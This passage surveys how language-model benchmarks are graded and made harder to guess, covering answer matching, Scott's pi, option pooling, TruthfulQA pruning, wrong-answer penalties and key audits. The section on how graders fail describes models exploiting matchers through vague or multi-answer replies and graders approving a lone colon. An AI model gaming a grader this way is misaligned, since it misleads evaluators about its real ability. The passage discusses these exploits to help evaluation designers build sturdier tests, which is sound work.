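Exact match accepts an answer only if its text is the same as a listed answer, usually after a program standardizes capitals and punctuation. Symbolic or numeric comparison checks whether two answers are mathematically equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5. In answer matching, a language model uses the question to check whether the answer means the same as the key. A model can also grade an answer without the key, but then it has to determine whether the answer is right, which can be almost as hard as answering the question.

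*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares several graders on answers to general-knowledge questions, including 400 answers that people had checked against the facts. For mathematics, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from earlier studies.

| Grader | Errors found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Refused 82% of correct answers, accepted 1% of wrong ones | Feng and colleagues |
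| Symbolic or numeric comparison | Refused 10% of correct answers to math problems, accepted no wrong ones | Gupta and Joshi |
| Answer matching | Refused 20% of correct answers, accepted 3% of wrong ones | Feng and colleagues |
| Model without the key | More than 80% of its errors were wrong answers accepted | Chandak and colleagues |

Rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so it makes sense to apply them first and give a language model only the answers they reject. *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn to solve olympiad problems from textbooks, does this. Its rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers, and the language model then accepted another 1,753. If the language model judged every answer correctly, the rules alone found only 30% of the correct answers.

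Liu and colleagues instead choose the grader by the type of item, using rules for numbers, keywords and true/false lists and a language model for the rest. This method graded 98.5% of 600 answers correctly, compared with 97.3% for a language model alone. The difference is about seven answers, so the stronger argument for rules is that they take little compute and give the same result every time.

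### Measuring agreement with Scott's pi

Simple agreement can make a useless grader look good. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 70% of the time. Scott's pi (π) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree. Let a be the average of the shares they accept. If both accepted answers at random at that rate, they would agree on a share

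Pₑ = a² + (1 − a)²

For the grader that accepts everything, a is 0.85 (halfway between 0.70 and 1), Pₑ is 0.745, and π is −0.18. A grader that accepts 70% of answers and agrees with people 95% of the time has a π of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Chandak and colleagues chose π over the better-known Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate. At the same level of agreement, kappa is higher for a grader whose acceptance rate is further from the human rate. Kappa would be 0 for the grader that accepts everything, while π is −0.18.

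### Testing answer matching

In the first test, in July 2025, Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems that rules can grade reliably. They then compared several ways of grading its answers against the rule-based grades.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
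| DeepSeek v3 judging without the key | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the disagreements with ordinary multiple choice, the model was right with the options and wrong without them. The comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice, because answer matching and the rules grade the same written answer, while multiple choice requires a second attempt at the problem, and some of the disagreement would appear between any two attempts.

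Judging the options separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43 because it gave credit for many of the wrong items.

Rules cannot grade answers written in ordinary language, so people graded the answers in the second test. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers drew 800 questions, balanced across subjects, from those that had passed the language-model filter. They gave 200 each to GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. All four models answered all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions.

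Two members of the team then independently rated how well each answer matched the key, on a scale from 1 to 5. They could search the web and use a calculator, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro answer and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question with its four answers. They also rated whether the question was specific enough without its options and whether it had only one correct answer. The comparison used only questions that both people rated at least 4 on both of these criteria.

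Recent language models agreed with the two human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged without the answer key did clearly worse. Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to compare.

These results apply to clear questions with trustworthy answer keys. The human graders checked answers against the key, so they also marked a correct answer wrong if the key didn't include it.

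### How graders fail

Feng and colleagues had people check the facts instead, which is why they found that answer matching rejected as many as 20% of correct answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers originally labeled wrong in their dataset were factually correct. A matcher given an incomplete or outdated list of answers will reject correct answers missing from its list, however well it recognizes paraphrases. When they used a more detailed grading procedure and also gave the grader evidence from Wikipedia, the share of correct answers rejected fell to 8%, but the share of wrong answers accepted rose to 7%.

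Automatic math graders can reject correct answers that are written in a different notation. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common math graders accepted between 54% and 95% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. One grader also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more. That is a serious fault in a benchmark that uses large whole numbers to prevent guessing. A 1% tolerance on every number would have the same effect, so the grader needs to require an exact match for exact counts.

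A matcher might also accept a vague answer. Khatore and colleagues prompted two models to be vague and include several answers when they were unsure. For a question about how the wavelengths of doubly ionized lithium compare with hydrogen's, one model's output described them as shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", without stating that they are one ninth as long.

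When matchers gave only a correct-or-incorrect verdict, this tactic changed the verdict from wrong to right for at most 9% of GPQA-Diamond answers, and overall it usually lowered scores. Partial credit was easier to exploit, with the tactic raising the scores of 13% to 49% of answers. One small matcher, Gemma 2 2B, accepted far too many answers, sometimes every answer in a group. The prompts were fixed, so a model trained against a matcher might find a more effective tactic. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model graders that approved a reply consisting of a single colon.

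The matching prompt that Chandak and colleagues used allows an answer to contain "additional possible correct answers" as long as it covers the key, so a model might get credit for listing three candidates. A designer can prevent this by asking for one final answer and telling the matcher to reject lists. For short answers, a length limit also helps. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) accepts a reply that contains the key only if it is at most five times as long as the key or fifteen tokens longer, whichever allows more. Without the limit, a model could get credit for copying the whole source passage.

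Multiple choice has grading errors too, because a program has to find the chosen letter in the model's reply. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that simple text patterns agreed well with people when models had to answer in a set format (Cohen's kappa of 0.98), but less well when models reasoned first (0.84). *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reports a worse case, in which one video benchmark's official scorer gave a set of replies 17% and a more flexible scorer gave the same replies 51%. Most of the replies were letters in parentheses, which the official scorer did not accept.

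To measure how often a grader wrongly accepts or wrongly refuses answers, a designer can have people check equal numbers of accepted and refused answers. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, did this with 200 answers. The human checker rejected one of the 100 accepted answers and accepted six of the 100 refused ones. If a grader with these error rates accepts 60% of all answers, the corrected accuracy is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.06, or about 62%. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, checked 600 answers and found that people tended to disagree with the grader on the same answers they disagreed about with each other, which suggests unclear answers rather than a bad grader.

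### Lost shortcuts or lost information

When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by over 20%, and the best model scored 60%. GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the rankings, while Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropped. Newer models still lose points without the options. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), removing them from GPQA-Diamond lowered the average score of 11 models from 66% to 51% and the best score from 91% to 77%.

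Correcting for guessing lowers the average score from 66% to 55%, which accounts for 11 of the 15 points it fell. It lowers the top score only from 91% to 88%, which accounts for 3 of the 14 points. The rest of each fall could come from models using the options to do better than random guessing, or from questions that became unclear without the options.

Chandak and colleagues' result covers only the 126 questions that both raters considered specific, so unclear questions should have little effect on it. But the raters could see the answer key, and a question tends to look more specific to someone who knows the answer.

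Calculation problems are a cleaner test, because they normally state everything the solver needs. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 such problems, once with four options and once with instructions to write a program that computed the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 61.9% without, even though any result within 20% of the key counted as correct. Models often calculated a wrong value and then chose the nearest option, as Gemma did with the entropy question.

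Some of the answer keys were wrong. These errors lowered scores more for computed answers, because a model choosing among options can still pick the one wrongly marked correct. After Ran and colleagues removed those items and corrected for guessing, gaps of 12 to 27 points remained. Having to write a program may explain part of the gap for the weakest models, but it made little difference for the stronger ones.

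The options in a video question can carry a lot of information. Piercy and colleagues had an agent answer without seeing the options, then had a separate model that could not see the video match each answer to the closest option. They also tried showing the agent the options only at its last step.

| Scoring method | EgoSchema (5 options) | LVBench (4 options) |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer, two different graders | 18% and 24% | 59% and 53% |
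| Open answer matched to the closest option | 73% | 68% |
| Options shown at the last step | 81% | 79% |
| Options shown from the start | 81% | 82% |

On EgoSchema, matching answers to options raises the score by about 50 points. Correcting for guesses among five options lowers the matched score from 73% to 66%, still far above the open score. Most of the agent's answers evidently pointed to the right option without containing what the graders wanted, so the open score is a poor measure of what the agent understood. On LVBench, the same correction lowers the matched score from 68% to 57%, about the same as the open score, so there is little sign of lost information. The correction is rough because the matching model could decline to choose.

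A designer can check a conversion by matching the open answers to the old options. If this raises the score by much more than guessing would, the new questions or their answer keys probably need to be more precise.

When the agents saw the options only at the last step, all three scored within 3.4 points of their ordinary multiple-choice results on all six benchmarks. The options therefore helped mainly with choosing an answer, and hardly at all with searching the video. But seeing the options at the end can both clarify the question and help an agent eliminate wrong answers, and this result doesn't separate the two effects.

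Options can also mislead models. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared open and multiple-choice answers to the same questions about long recordings. In 19% of cases a model answered correctly only with the options, and in 6% only without them. Another 39% of the open answers were partly right and did not count. On one question, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when given the options.

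### What training on multiple choice does

Guessable questions can also reward bad reasoning in training. In November 2025, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of multiple-choice training on two small vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 multiple-choice items, and separately on items rewritten as open questions. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

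| Model and training | Multiple-choice score | Open score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 36.6% | 21.3% |
| Trained on multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% |
| Trained on rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Trained on multiple choice | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Trained on rewritten questions | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice scores by about 4 points but lowered scores on open questions by 1.6 and 3.8 points. Training on the rewritten questions raised both.

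An earlier comparison in the same study removed the options from suitable questions. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, multiple-choice training lowered the 7B model's score on the open questions from 21.4% to 17.1%. The 3B model's score on MMMU and both models' scores on MMLU-Pro each fell by less than one point. With only 400 to 500 questions in each set, differences that small could be due to chance.

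The gains from the rewritten questions partly reflect practice with the format. The open tests in the table were rewritten in the same way as the training questions, so they also include the true/false lists. On EMMA, where half the items are such lists, the 7B model's open score rose from 10.2% to 17.1%. On MMLU-Pro, where a fifth of the items are, it rose from 39.0% to 43.0%. The models trained on multiple choice may have lost points even when their reasoning was sound, because a model that has learned to reply with a letter may fail to give a number or a list in the form the rules expect.

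## Keeping multiple choice and making it harder to guess

An open-ended question needs a grader that recognizes every correct answer, and some questions make no sense without their options. A designer may therefore prefer to keep the options and reduce how much guessing can raise a score.

### The case for keeping the options

The biggest advantage of multiple choice is its grading. Once a program has found the letter in a model's reply, comparing it with the key takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. The open-answer graders in the last section all marked some correct answers wrong.

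Keeping the answer options also lets designers compare models with people. Many benchmarks reuse exams that people have taken, and the scores can be compared fairly only if the model sees the same options.

Choosing among candidates is also the actual task for some models. In their 2025 position paper on multiple choice, Balepur and colleagues mention models that grade other models' answers and models that reorder search results. They add that a popular alternative, in which people or models judge replies to typical user requests, is hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game.

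Balepur and colleagues still argue against multiple choice as the standard format. Models that pick good answers do not reliably write good ones, and users seldom ask models to choose between answers. They estimate that at most 7% of requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations called for evaluating or comparing answers. Multiple-choice questions also tend to test recall more than analysis, and they work badly where opinions differ. In a study of commonsense questions that Balepur and colleagues cite, people rated a distractor as the most plausible option more than a fifth of the time. The format therefore suits factual questions best, especially when the goal is to test how well a model judges answers proposed by others.

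### Changing the options

Six common repairs change the 25% chance level of a four-option item by very different amounts.

| Repair | What the solver sees | Blind chance of full credit |
|---|---|---|
| More options | Ten options, one of them right | 10% |
| "None of the above" | Four options, with this phrase in place of one | 25% |
| Paired questions | Two four-option questions, both of which must be right | 6% |
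| Select all that apply | Eight options, at least two of them right | 0.4% |
| Neutral labels | Four options with dashes instead of letters | 25% |
| Pooled answers | Five questions that share 20 options | 5% for one question, 1 in 1.9 million for all five |

These odds don't account for elimination, which is often the larger problem. Adding options makes elimination harder only if the new ones are plausible. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) added city names to four-option biology questions. One question, for example, listed Delhi and Kyoto alongside the cranial cavity as possible locations of the pituitary gland. With ten options, the models' scores fell by 9% to 13% of their original value.

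That drop is larger than guessing can explain. A model that scores 85% with four options, guessing blindly when it doesn't know the answer, would lose only about 3.5% of its score with ten. The cities must have caused the models to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, so the new score partly measures how easily irrelevant material distracts a model. Ivanov and Volkov tested models from 2024 and expected reasoning models to cope better.

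Plausible distractors bring a different risk, because some turn out to be correct. *BenchMarker* flagged this fault in 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but a language model added the distractor "does not change", which is also correct.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) keeps the number of options the same but uses a program to replace one at random with "None of the above", placed at the end of the list. In a four-option question, this removes the correct answer a quarter of the time, making "None of the above" correct. A solver can no longer settle for the least bad option, because all the remaining original options may be wrong.

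Across 18 open-weight models and six benchmarks, scores fell by an average of 12.1 points. Individual models lost between 7 and 20 points, which changed some rankings. Qwen2.5-7B trailed Llama 3.1 70B by 2 points on the original items and by 12 on the new ones. Step-by-step reasoning hardly reduced the drop, which was 5.2 points with it and 5.6 without it on MMLU and two of its revisions.

The method fails on items that ask for the best answer when other options are also partly right. If the program deletes the best definition of "media convergence", the second-best definition is now the best available, so "None of the above" may not be the correct answer. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such items, which make up about 20% of the MMLU family, and left them unchanged.

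The drop is also hard to interpret, because a model may favor or avoid the phrase itself. The reasoning models in the test-exploiter study chose a similar option far too often. A designer can check for this preference by reporting accuracy separately for items that kept their original correct answer and items that lost it.

Pairing questions is less useful. Ivanov and Volkov had models answer two questions in one reply. On the biology questions, accuracy per question fell by 1% of its original value for Mistral Large and by 32% for GPT-4o mini. Training GPT-4o mini on other paired questions reduced its drop to 24%, so part of the drop came from the unfamiliar format. Designers can get the same lower odds of guessing correctly by asking the two questions separately and giving credit only when both answers are right.

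Pairs of questions work better when they have the same options but different correct answers. In a contrast pair from Balepur and colleagues, one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. Both offer "the sun" and "rain" as options. A model that relies only on the options tends to give the same answer to both questions, which cannot be right each time. People usually have to write these pairs by hand, which limits their number.

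Asking for every correct option increases the number of possible answers much more. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 27 models on their select-all-that-apply questions. The best, OpenAI's o3, chose exactly the right set 41.8% of the time. Most models chose too few options. When the prompt gave the number of correct options, the average for three models rose from 33% to 54%.

Stating how many options are correct makes guessing easier, since eight options allow 247 possible answers of two or more options but only 56 of exactly three. But 56 is still too many for blind guessing to explain a gain of 21 points. More likely, the models could identify many of the correct options but selected too many or too few when they weren't told the number. An all-or-nothing score on such items partly measures how many options a model tends to select.

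Option labels can also give away answers. For *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary key. They included five solved examples in the prompt and moved the key to a chosen position in both the examples and the test question. With lettered options, some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and had each model write out its chosen option. A small language model matched the reply to the option closest in meaning. Several models' scores fell almost to 25%, although others stayed at about 50%. On real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between option orders fell to about a third of its previous value, and average accuracy dropped only slightly. Dashes make it harder to copy a position, but models can still use the content of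 the options to guess as easily as before. Varying the position of the correct answer in the solved examples would also remove much of the cue.

### Pooling the answers of neighboring questions

Answer pooling makes elimination harder without any new options. Consider two questions about metals:

- Which element has atomic number 74: tantalum, tungsten, rhenium or osmium?
- Which element has atomic number 78: iridium, platinum, gold or mercury?

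A blind guesser gets both four-option questions right 1 time in 16. In the pooled version, the solver sees both questions with a single list of all eight metals and can use each metal only once, so the chance of guessing both falls to 1/8 × 1/7, or 1 in 56. For N questions and M different options, the chance of guessing all the answers is (M − N)!/M!.

Suppose a model can't identify element 74 directly but can rule out tantalum, rhenium and osmium. It gets the original item right by elimination. In the pool, it also has to rule out iridium, platinum, gold and mercury. The added options don't lower the score of a model that can identify tungsten without elimination.

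*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, which proposed the method in September 2026, therefore calls the difference between the two scores the "elimination credit". The study made pooled versions of eight benchmarks and tested 18 models, and every model scored lower on the pooled version of every benchmark it took. These are some results for QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, with five questions and 20 options per group.

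| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 points |

Weak models lost the most points, so the gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 points to 46. The two models in the middle of the table swapped places. Blind guessing accounts for only part of the drop. After the usual correction for guessing, Qwen2.5-7B's original score of 70.4% corresponds to knowing 60.5% of the answers. A model that knew that many and guessed the rest among 20 options would score 62.5%. That leaves about 16 points of Qwen2.5-7B's 24-point drop to be explained by its earlier use of elimination and by confusion among the extra options.

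A pooled prompt is longer, which might lower scores by itself. To test this, the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. All 11 text models then scored at least as well on QuALITY as they had with ordinary multiple choice. The pooled format evidently doesn't lower scores much by itself, although such easy distractors could hide a small drop.

Pooling can also create a second correct answer. The question "Which of these is denser than gold: platinum, silver, mercury or lead?" has one correct answer, but pooling it with the question about element 74 adds rhenium and osmium, which are also denser than gold. The study's screening models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions for this fault. Excluding the affected groups raised the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered entirely correctly from 52% to 56%.

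Pooling needs several questions about the same passage or topic. The study also tested models that answered directly or with as little reasoning as possible, so it does not show how much credit a model would lose when it reasons at length. Pooling is still the most promising of the six repairs, because it makes it harder to guess by elimination and can reuse options that people have already checked.

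### Writing options that look alike

A designer who writes new items can avoid many cues. Teachers have long had rules for this, and *BenchMarker* uses a list of 19. Several require options to be alike in length, grammar and kind. The examples below are illustrations, except for the city names.

| Rule | Breach | What a guesser can use |
|---|---|---|
| Make the options similar in length and detail | "Tin", "lead", "zinc" and "tungsten, which melts at about 3,400 °C" | Writers tend to add detail to the right answer |
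| Make every option fit the grammar of the question | "Brass is an": alloy, mineral, salt, gas | Only "alloy" can follow "an" |
| Offer things of the same kind | "Which element did lamp makers use for filaments?": tungsten, glass, steel, water | Only tungsten is an element |
| Make every distractor plausible | City names beside body cavities | The solver can ignore the cities |
| Put numbers in order | 56, 74, 12, 90 | The writer may have a habit of placing the key second or third |

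Balepur and colleagues add that the key and the distractors should come from the same source, unlike those in HellaSwag.

*BenchMarker* checks each rule separately. A language model receives the rule's definition with three items that break it and three that follow it, then decides whether a new item breaks it. To test these judgments, the researchers collected 3,419 human labels on items from AI benchmarks and used 4,123 existing labels on exam questions written for students.

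Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 82% of the time on the benchmark items (Cohen's kappa 0.53), while a checker that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74% of the time. On the exam questions, where flaws were rarer, Gemini agreed 86% of the time (kappa 0.33), while a checker that never reported a flaw would have agreed 93% of the time. The finished tool uses the best model for each rule, so it may do somewhat better. It is good enough to choose items for a person to review, but too unreliable to delete items automatically.

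The researchers ran the tool on 12 benchmarks. The average HellaSwag item broke about eight of the 19 rules, and the average MMLU item broke about two. Common faults included unclear questions, options that did not fit the question's grammar, and implausible wrong answers. Benchmarks built from student exams had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or models.

Ten models averaged 77% on MMLU items with two or more writing flaws and 83% on the rest. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, they averaged 45% on the flawed items and 57% on the rest. The flawed items may have been harder in other ways, but many of these flaws would confuse a model that knows the subject. Because guessing cues raise scores and confusing wording lowers them, a total score can look reasonable even when the items have both faults.

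Across the 12 benchmarks, removing the items with at least two flaws moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. The top four models had originally scored within two points of each other. Removing the same number of items at random changed the order less. Removing the items that *BenchMarker* classed as having shortcuts did not change the order.

Asking language models to fix the flaws had mixed results. GPT-5.2, a Claude Sonnet model and Qwen 235B each rewrote items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new flaw. A designer therefore needs to rerun the checks after every round of edits.

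### Pruning TruthfulQA to 476 pairs

TruthfulQA's current version asks a model to choose between one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that the true and false answers look different. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones.

They measured six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long those words are on average and how varied they are. A simple statistical classifier given only these features, not the questions, identified answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy. Without the count of negations, its accuracy was 62.5%.

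Namjoo and colleagues then deleted pairs one at a time. Their program scores each pair by how strongly it follows the overall pattern, for example by having more negations in its true answer. It removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the classifier can hardly separate true answers from false ones. Finally, it restores any pair it can without exceeding the limit. Of 790 pairs, 476 remained, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%.

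The pruned set ranks models in much the same order as the full set. For 14 open-weight models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Random sets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full set, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. Some change in the ranking is welcome, because models may differ in how much they benefit from the cues.

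In another test, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers to recognize true answers, using internal representations from different language models. They tested them on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was the longer, more hedged one. Five classifiers did significantly better after training on the pruned set than after training on the full one. Accuracy for the one based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 27% to 45%, which is still no better than chance. Training on the full set had led it to pick the wrong answer more often than the right one.

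The method can find only patterns in its six features, much as the filter on the Ukrainian judges' exam caught only the leaks its own model could detect. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier that scored 83% on the full TruthfulQA pairs, so the answers contain more information than these features capture. Some of that information is legitimate. The natural answer to a question about a misconception is often "no", and a set with fewer such answers represents the subject less faithfully.

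Models can answer 83% of TruthfulQA items without the question. *BenchMarker* classes only 6% of the items as having shortcuts, which seems to contradict these findings, but the tool doesn't count most of the items that models can answer this way because the models can also reconstruct the question. It leaves these items out even if the true answer also stands out by its style.

### Taking marks off for wrong answers

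A scoring rule can discourage guessing without any change to the items. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses d points and a blank earns nothing. A blind guess among m options is right with probability 1/m, so its expected score is

1/m − d × (m − 1)/m

This is zero when d = 1/(m − 1), the deduction in Frary's formula. With four options, it is one third of a point.

Guessing still helps a solver with partial knowledge. A solver who has ruled out two of the four options has an even chance between the other two, so guessing gains an average of 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/3, or a third of a point. Ruling out one option gives an expected gain of one ninth of a point. In general, a solver who thinks an answer has probability p of being right can expect to gain by giving it whenever p is greater than d/(1 + d), where d is the penalty for a wrong answer.

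| Deduction for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

Deducting a full point for each wrong answer removes the gain from guessing between two options. A model that guesses blindly among four options then loses an average of half a point per item, so the score depends heavily on whether the model skips questions it is likely to get wrong.

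If a model answers every question, deducting 1/(m − 1) only rescales its score. The penalty adds information only when models sometimes abstain, and then it also measures how readily they guess. Suppose two models can each answer 40% of the questions correctly, narrow another 20% to two options and do no better than chance on the rest. One answers every question and has an expected score of 47%. The other skips every question it would have to guess on and scores 40%, although both have the same knowledge.

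Models have not always responded sensibly to such rules. India's JEE, an engineering entrance exam, has multiple-choice questions with one right answer that award three marks for a right answer and deduct one for a wrong answer. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), GPT-4's total on the exam's multiple-choice questions fell from 308 to 198 marks when the prompt explained the marking scheme and allowed it to skip questions. It earned 85 fewer marks for right answers and lost 25 more for wrong ones.

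*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares scoring rules on 31 newer models. With a deduction of 1/(m − 1), the ranking stayed close to the ranking by plain accuracy. Most models rarely abstained on the easier benchmarks. The strong GPT-5 models seldom abstained on any benchmark, while Cohere's Command R+ abstained often.

Other rules changed the rankings more. In elimination scoring, a model lists the options it considers wrong and earns the fraction of distractors it has found, or nothing if it lists the correct answer. A model that can rule out two of three distractors earns two thirds of a point without guessing. But a model that lists two options at random can expect a third of a point, more than the quarter point expected from ordinary guessing. A variant removes this advantage by awarding a third of a point for each distractor listed and deducting a full point for listing the correct answer.

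Under a penalty, a model also needs to notice when it has no good answer. The pooling study tested this by deleting the correct answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and allowing the reply "none". Seven of eight open-weight models still answered at least 87% of the questions whose answers were missing. How often models abstained depended on how the test offered that option. In a multiple-choice version that printed "none of these" as an option, every model answered fewer of the questions whose answers were missing, but ten of the 11 also declined more questions that did have an answer.

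The size of the penalty also has to match the behavior a designer wants. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option and tells models that a right answer earns 4 points, a wrong one loses 0.5, 1 or 2, and abstaining earns nothing. If three options remain and a model assumes that one is right, it would expect a blind guess to earn an average of 1 point at the smallest penalty, 0.67 at the middle one and zero at the largest. A model that guesses under the two smaller penalties may simply be following the scoring rule.

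Designers who penalize wrong answers should state the penalty in the prompt. They should also publish how often each model abstains and how accurate it is when it has to answer every question. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a model skipped questions it would have answered correctly or ones it would have got wrong.

### When to repair, convert or delete

A designer can sort an existing set of multiple-choice items by asking these questions in order:

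1. **Does the item have one best answer?** If not, try rewording it. If experts still cannot settle on a key, delete it, because no change of format or scoring will help.
2. **Is the skill of interest producing an answer?** If so, and the question makes sense without its options and has an answer that a grader can mark reliably, convert it to an open question.
3. **Does the item need its options, or is the skill choosing among them?** If so, keep it. Make the options alike, and pool them if several items share a topic.
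4. **Do the options still give the key away?** Repeat the options-only test with a strong model that took no part in the repair, and read the flagged items. Rewrite those that leak through style, and delete those that nobody can fix.

Items from human exams are an exception if the purpose is to compare models with past candidates. New options would make the comparison invalid, so the designer should keep the original options and publish the options-only score beside the main result.

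Deleting items also makes a score less precise. Cutting TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 increases the standard error by about 29% at the same accuracy. When a large share of the items have the same fault, writing new options for them may be better than deleting them.

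## Auditing the finished set for wrong and unsolvable questions

A clear open question with thousands of possible answers is still useless if its answer key is wrong. Careful writing doesn't prevent wrong keys, because few people are qualified to check the hardest questions. The last step before publication is therefore to audit the finished set for broken items, which have either a wrong key or no answer that a solver could work out.

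### The audit, step by step

1. A second expert solves each item without seeing the key, and writes down the answer and the reasoning.
2. Where the answer differs from the key, the expert and the author compare their reasoning. If they cannot agree, a third person decides, or the item leaves the scored set.
3. The designer runs several strong models on the set. Someone rereads every item that nearly all of them miss, and a random sample of the items that nearly all of them get right.
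4. The designer publishes the changes under a new version number, lists what changed and why, and keeps the old version available.

The second step is necessary because experts make mistakes too. Suppose 50 keys in a set of 1,000 are wrong, and the second expert answers 90% of the items correctly. The expert's answers will conflict with nearly all of the 50 wrong keys, but also with 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only about a third of the conflicts come from a wrong key. For the same reason, the 15.4% disagreement rate that Phan and colleagues estimated for Humanity's Last Exam is not the share of wrong keys.

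Blind solving takes a lot of time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem in the benchmark takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A designer with such problems may be able to get a second solution only for a sample. Having each question's author write out a full solution takes less work. The contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* had to do this after the models had tried their questions, and in several cases it exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer.

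Scores from before and after a revision are not comparable. The designer should rerun the older models on the new version, or leave their scores listed under the old one.

### Why broken items collect among the unsolved ones

A model that answers a broken item sensibly still loses the point, so most broken items end up among those that models fail. Let b be the share of items that are broken and s the share of sound items that the models solve. If the models never match the key of a broken item, the broken share of the unsolved items is

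b/(b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

If 5% of the items are broken and models solve 60% of the sound items but none of the broken ones, then broken items make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40), or about 12%, of the unsolved items. This share rises as models improve, because they solve more of the sound items while the broken ones stay unsolved.

| Share of sound items solved | Unsolved items per 1,000 | Broken share of the unsolved items |
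|---|---|---|
| 60% | 430 | 12% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

Choosing questions that models fail also selects broken questions, as with the difficulty test for Humanity's Last Exam. The same effect makes the last few points on an older benchmark's leaderboard nearly meaningless, because a model can earn them only by matching wrong answers in the answer key.

The effect also makes auditing less work. When models solve 95% of the sound items, an auditor can find all 50 broken items in a set of 1,000 by rereading the 98 items the models fail. When they solve only 60%, the auditor has to reread 430.

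### What a difficulty screen does to guessable items

Screening against models also rejects items that no model can actually answer, because a model sometimes guesses correctly, and this happens more often when items have fewer answer options. Suppose a designer tries each draft item on five models and rejects it if any of them answers correctly. If the models can't answer a yes/no item and guess independently at random, the chance that all five guess wrong and the item survives is (1/2)⁵, or 3%. The screen therefore rejects 97% of such items. With four options, (3/4)⁵, or 24%, survive and the screen rejects 76%.

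Phan and colleagues accepted a multiple-choice question into Humanity's Last Exam even if one model answered it correctly, but they rejected an open-ended question if any model did. The last column of the table shows the effect of allowing one correct answer among five guessing models.

| Format | Discarded if one correct answer is enough to reject | Discarded if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 97% | 81% |
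| Four options | 76% | 37% |
| Ten options | 41% | 8% |
| Open, with a 1% chance of a lucky guess | 5% | 0.1% |

The allowance saves many good four-option items, but it also keeps some that one model really can solve. It does little for yes/no items.

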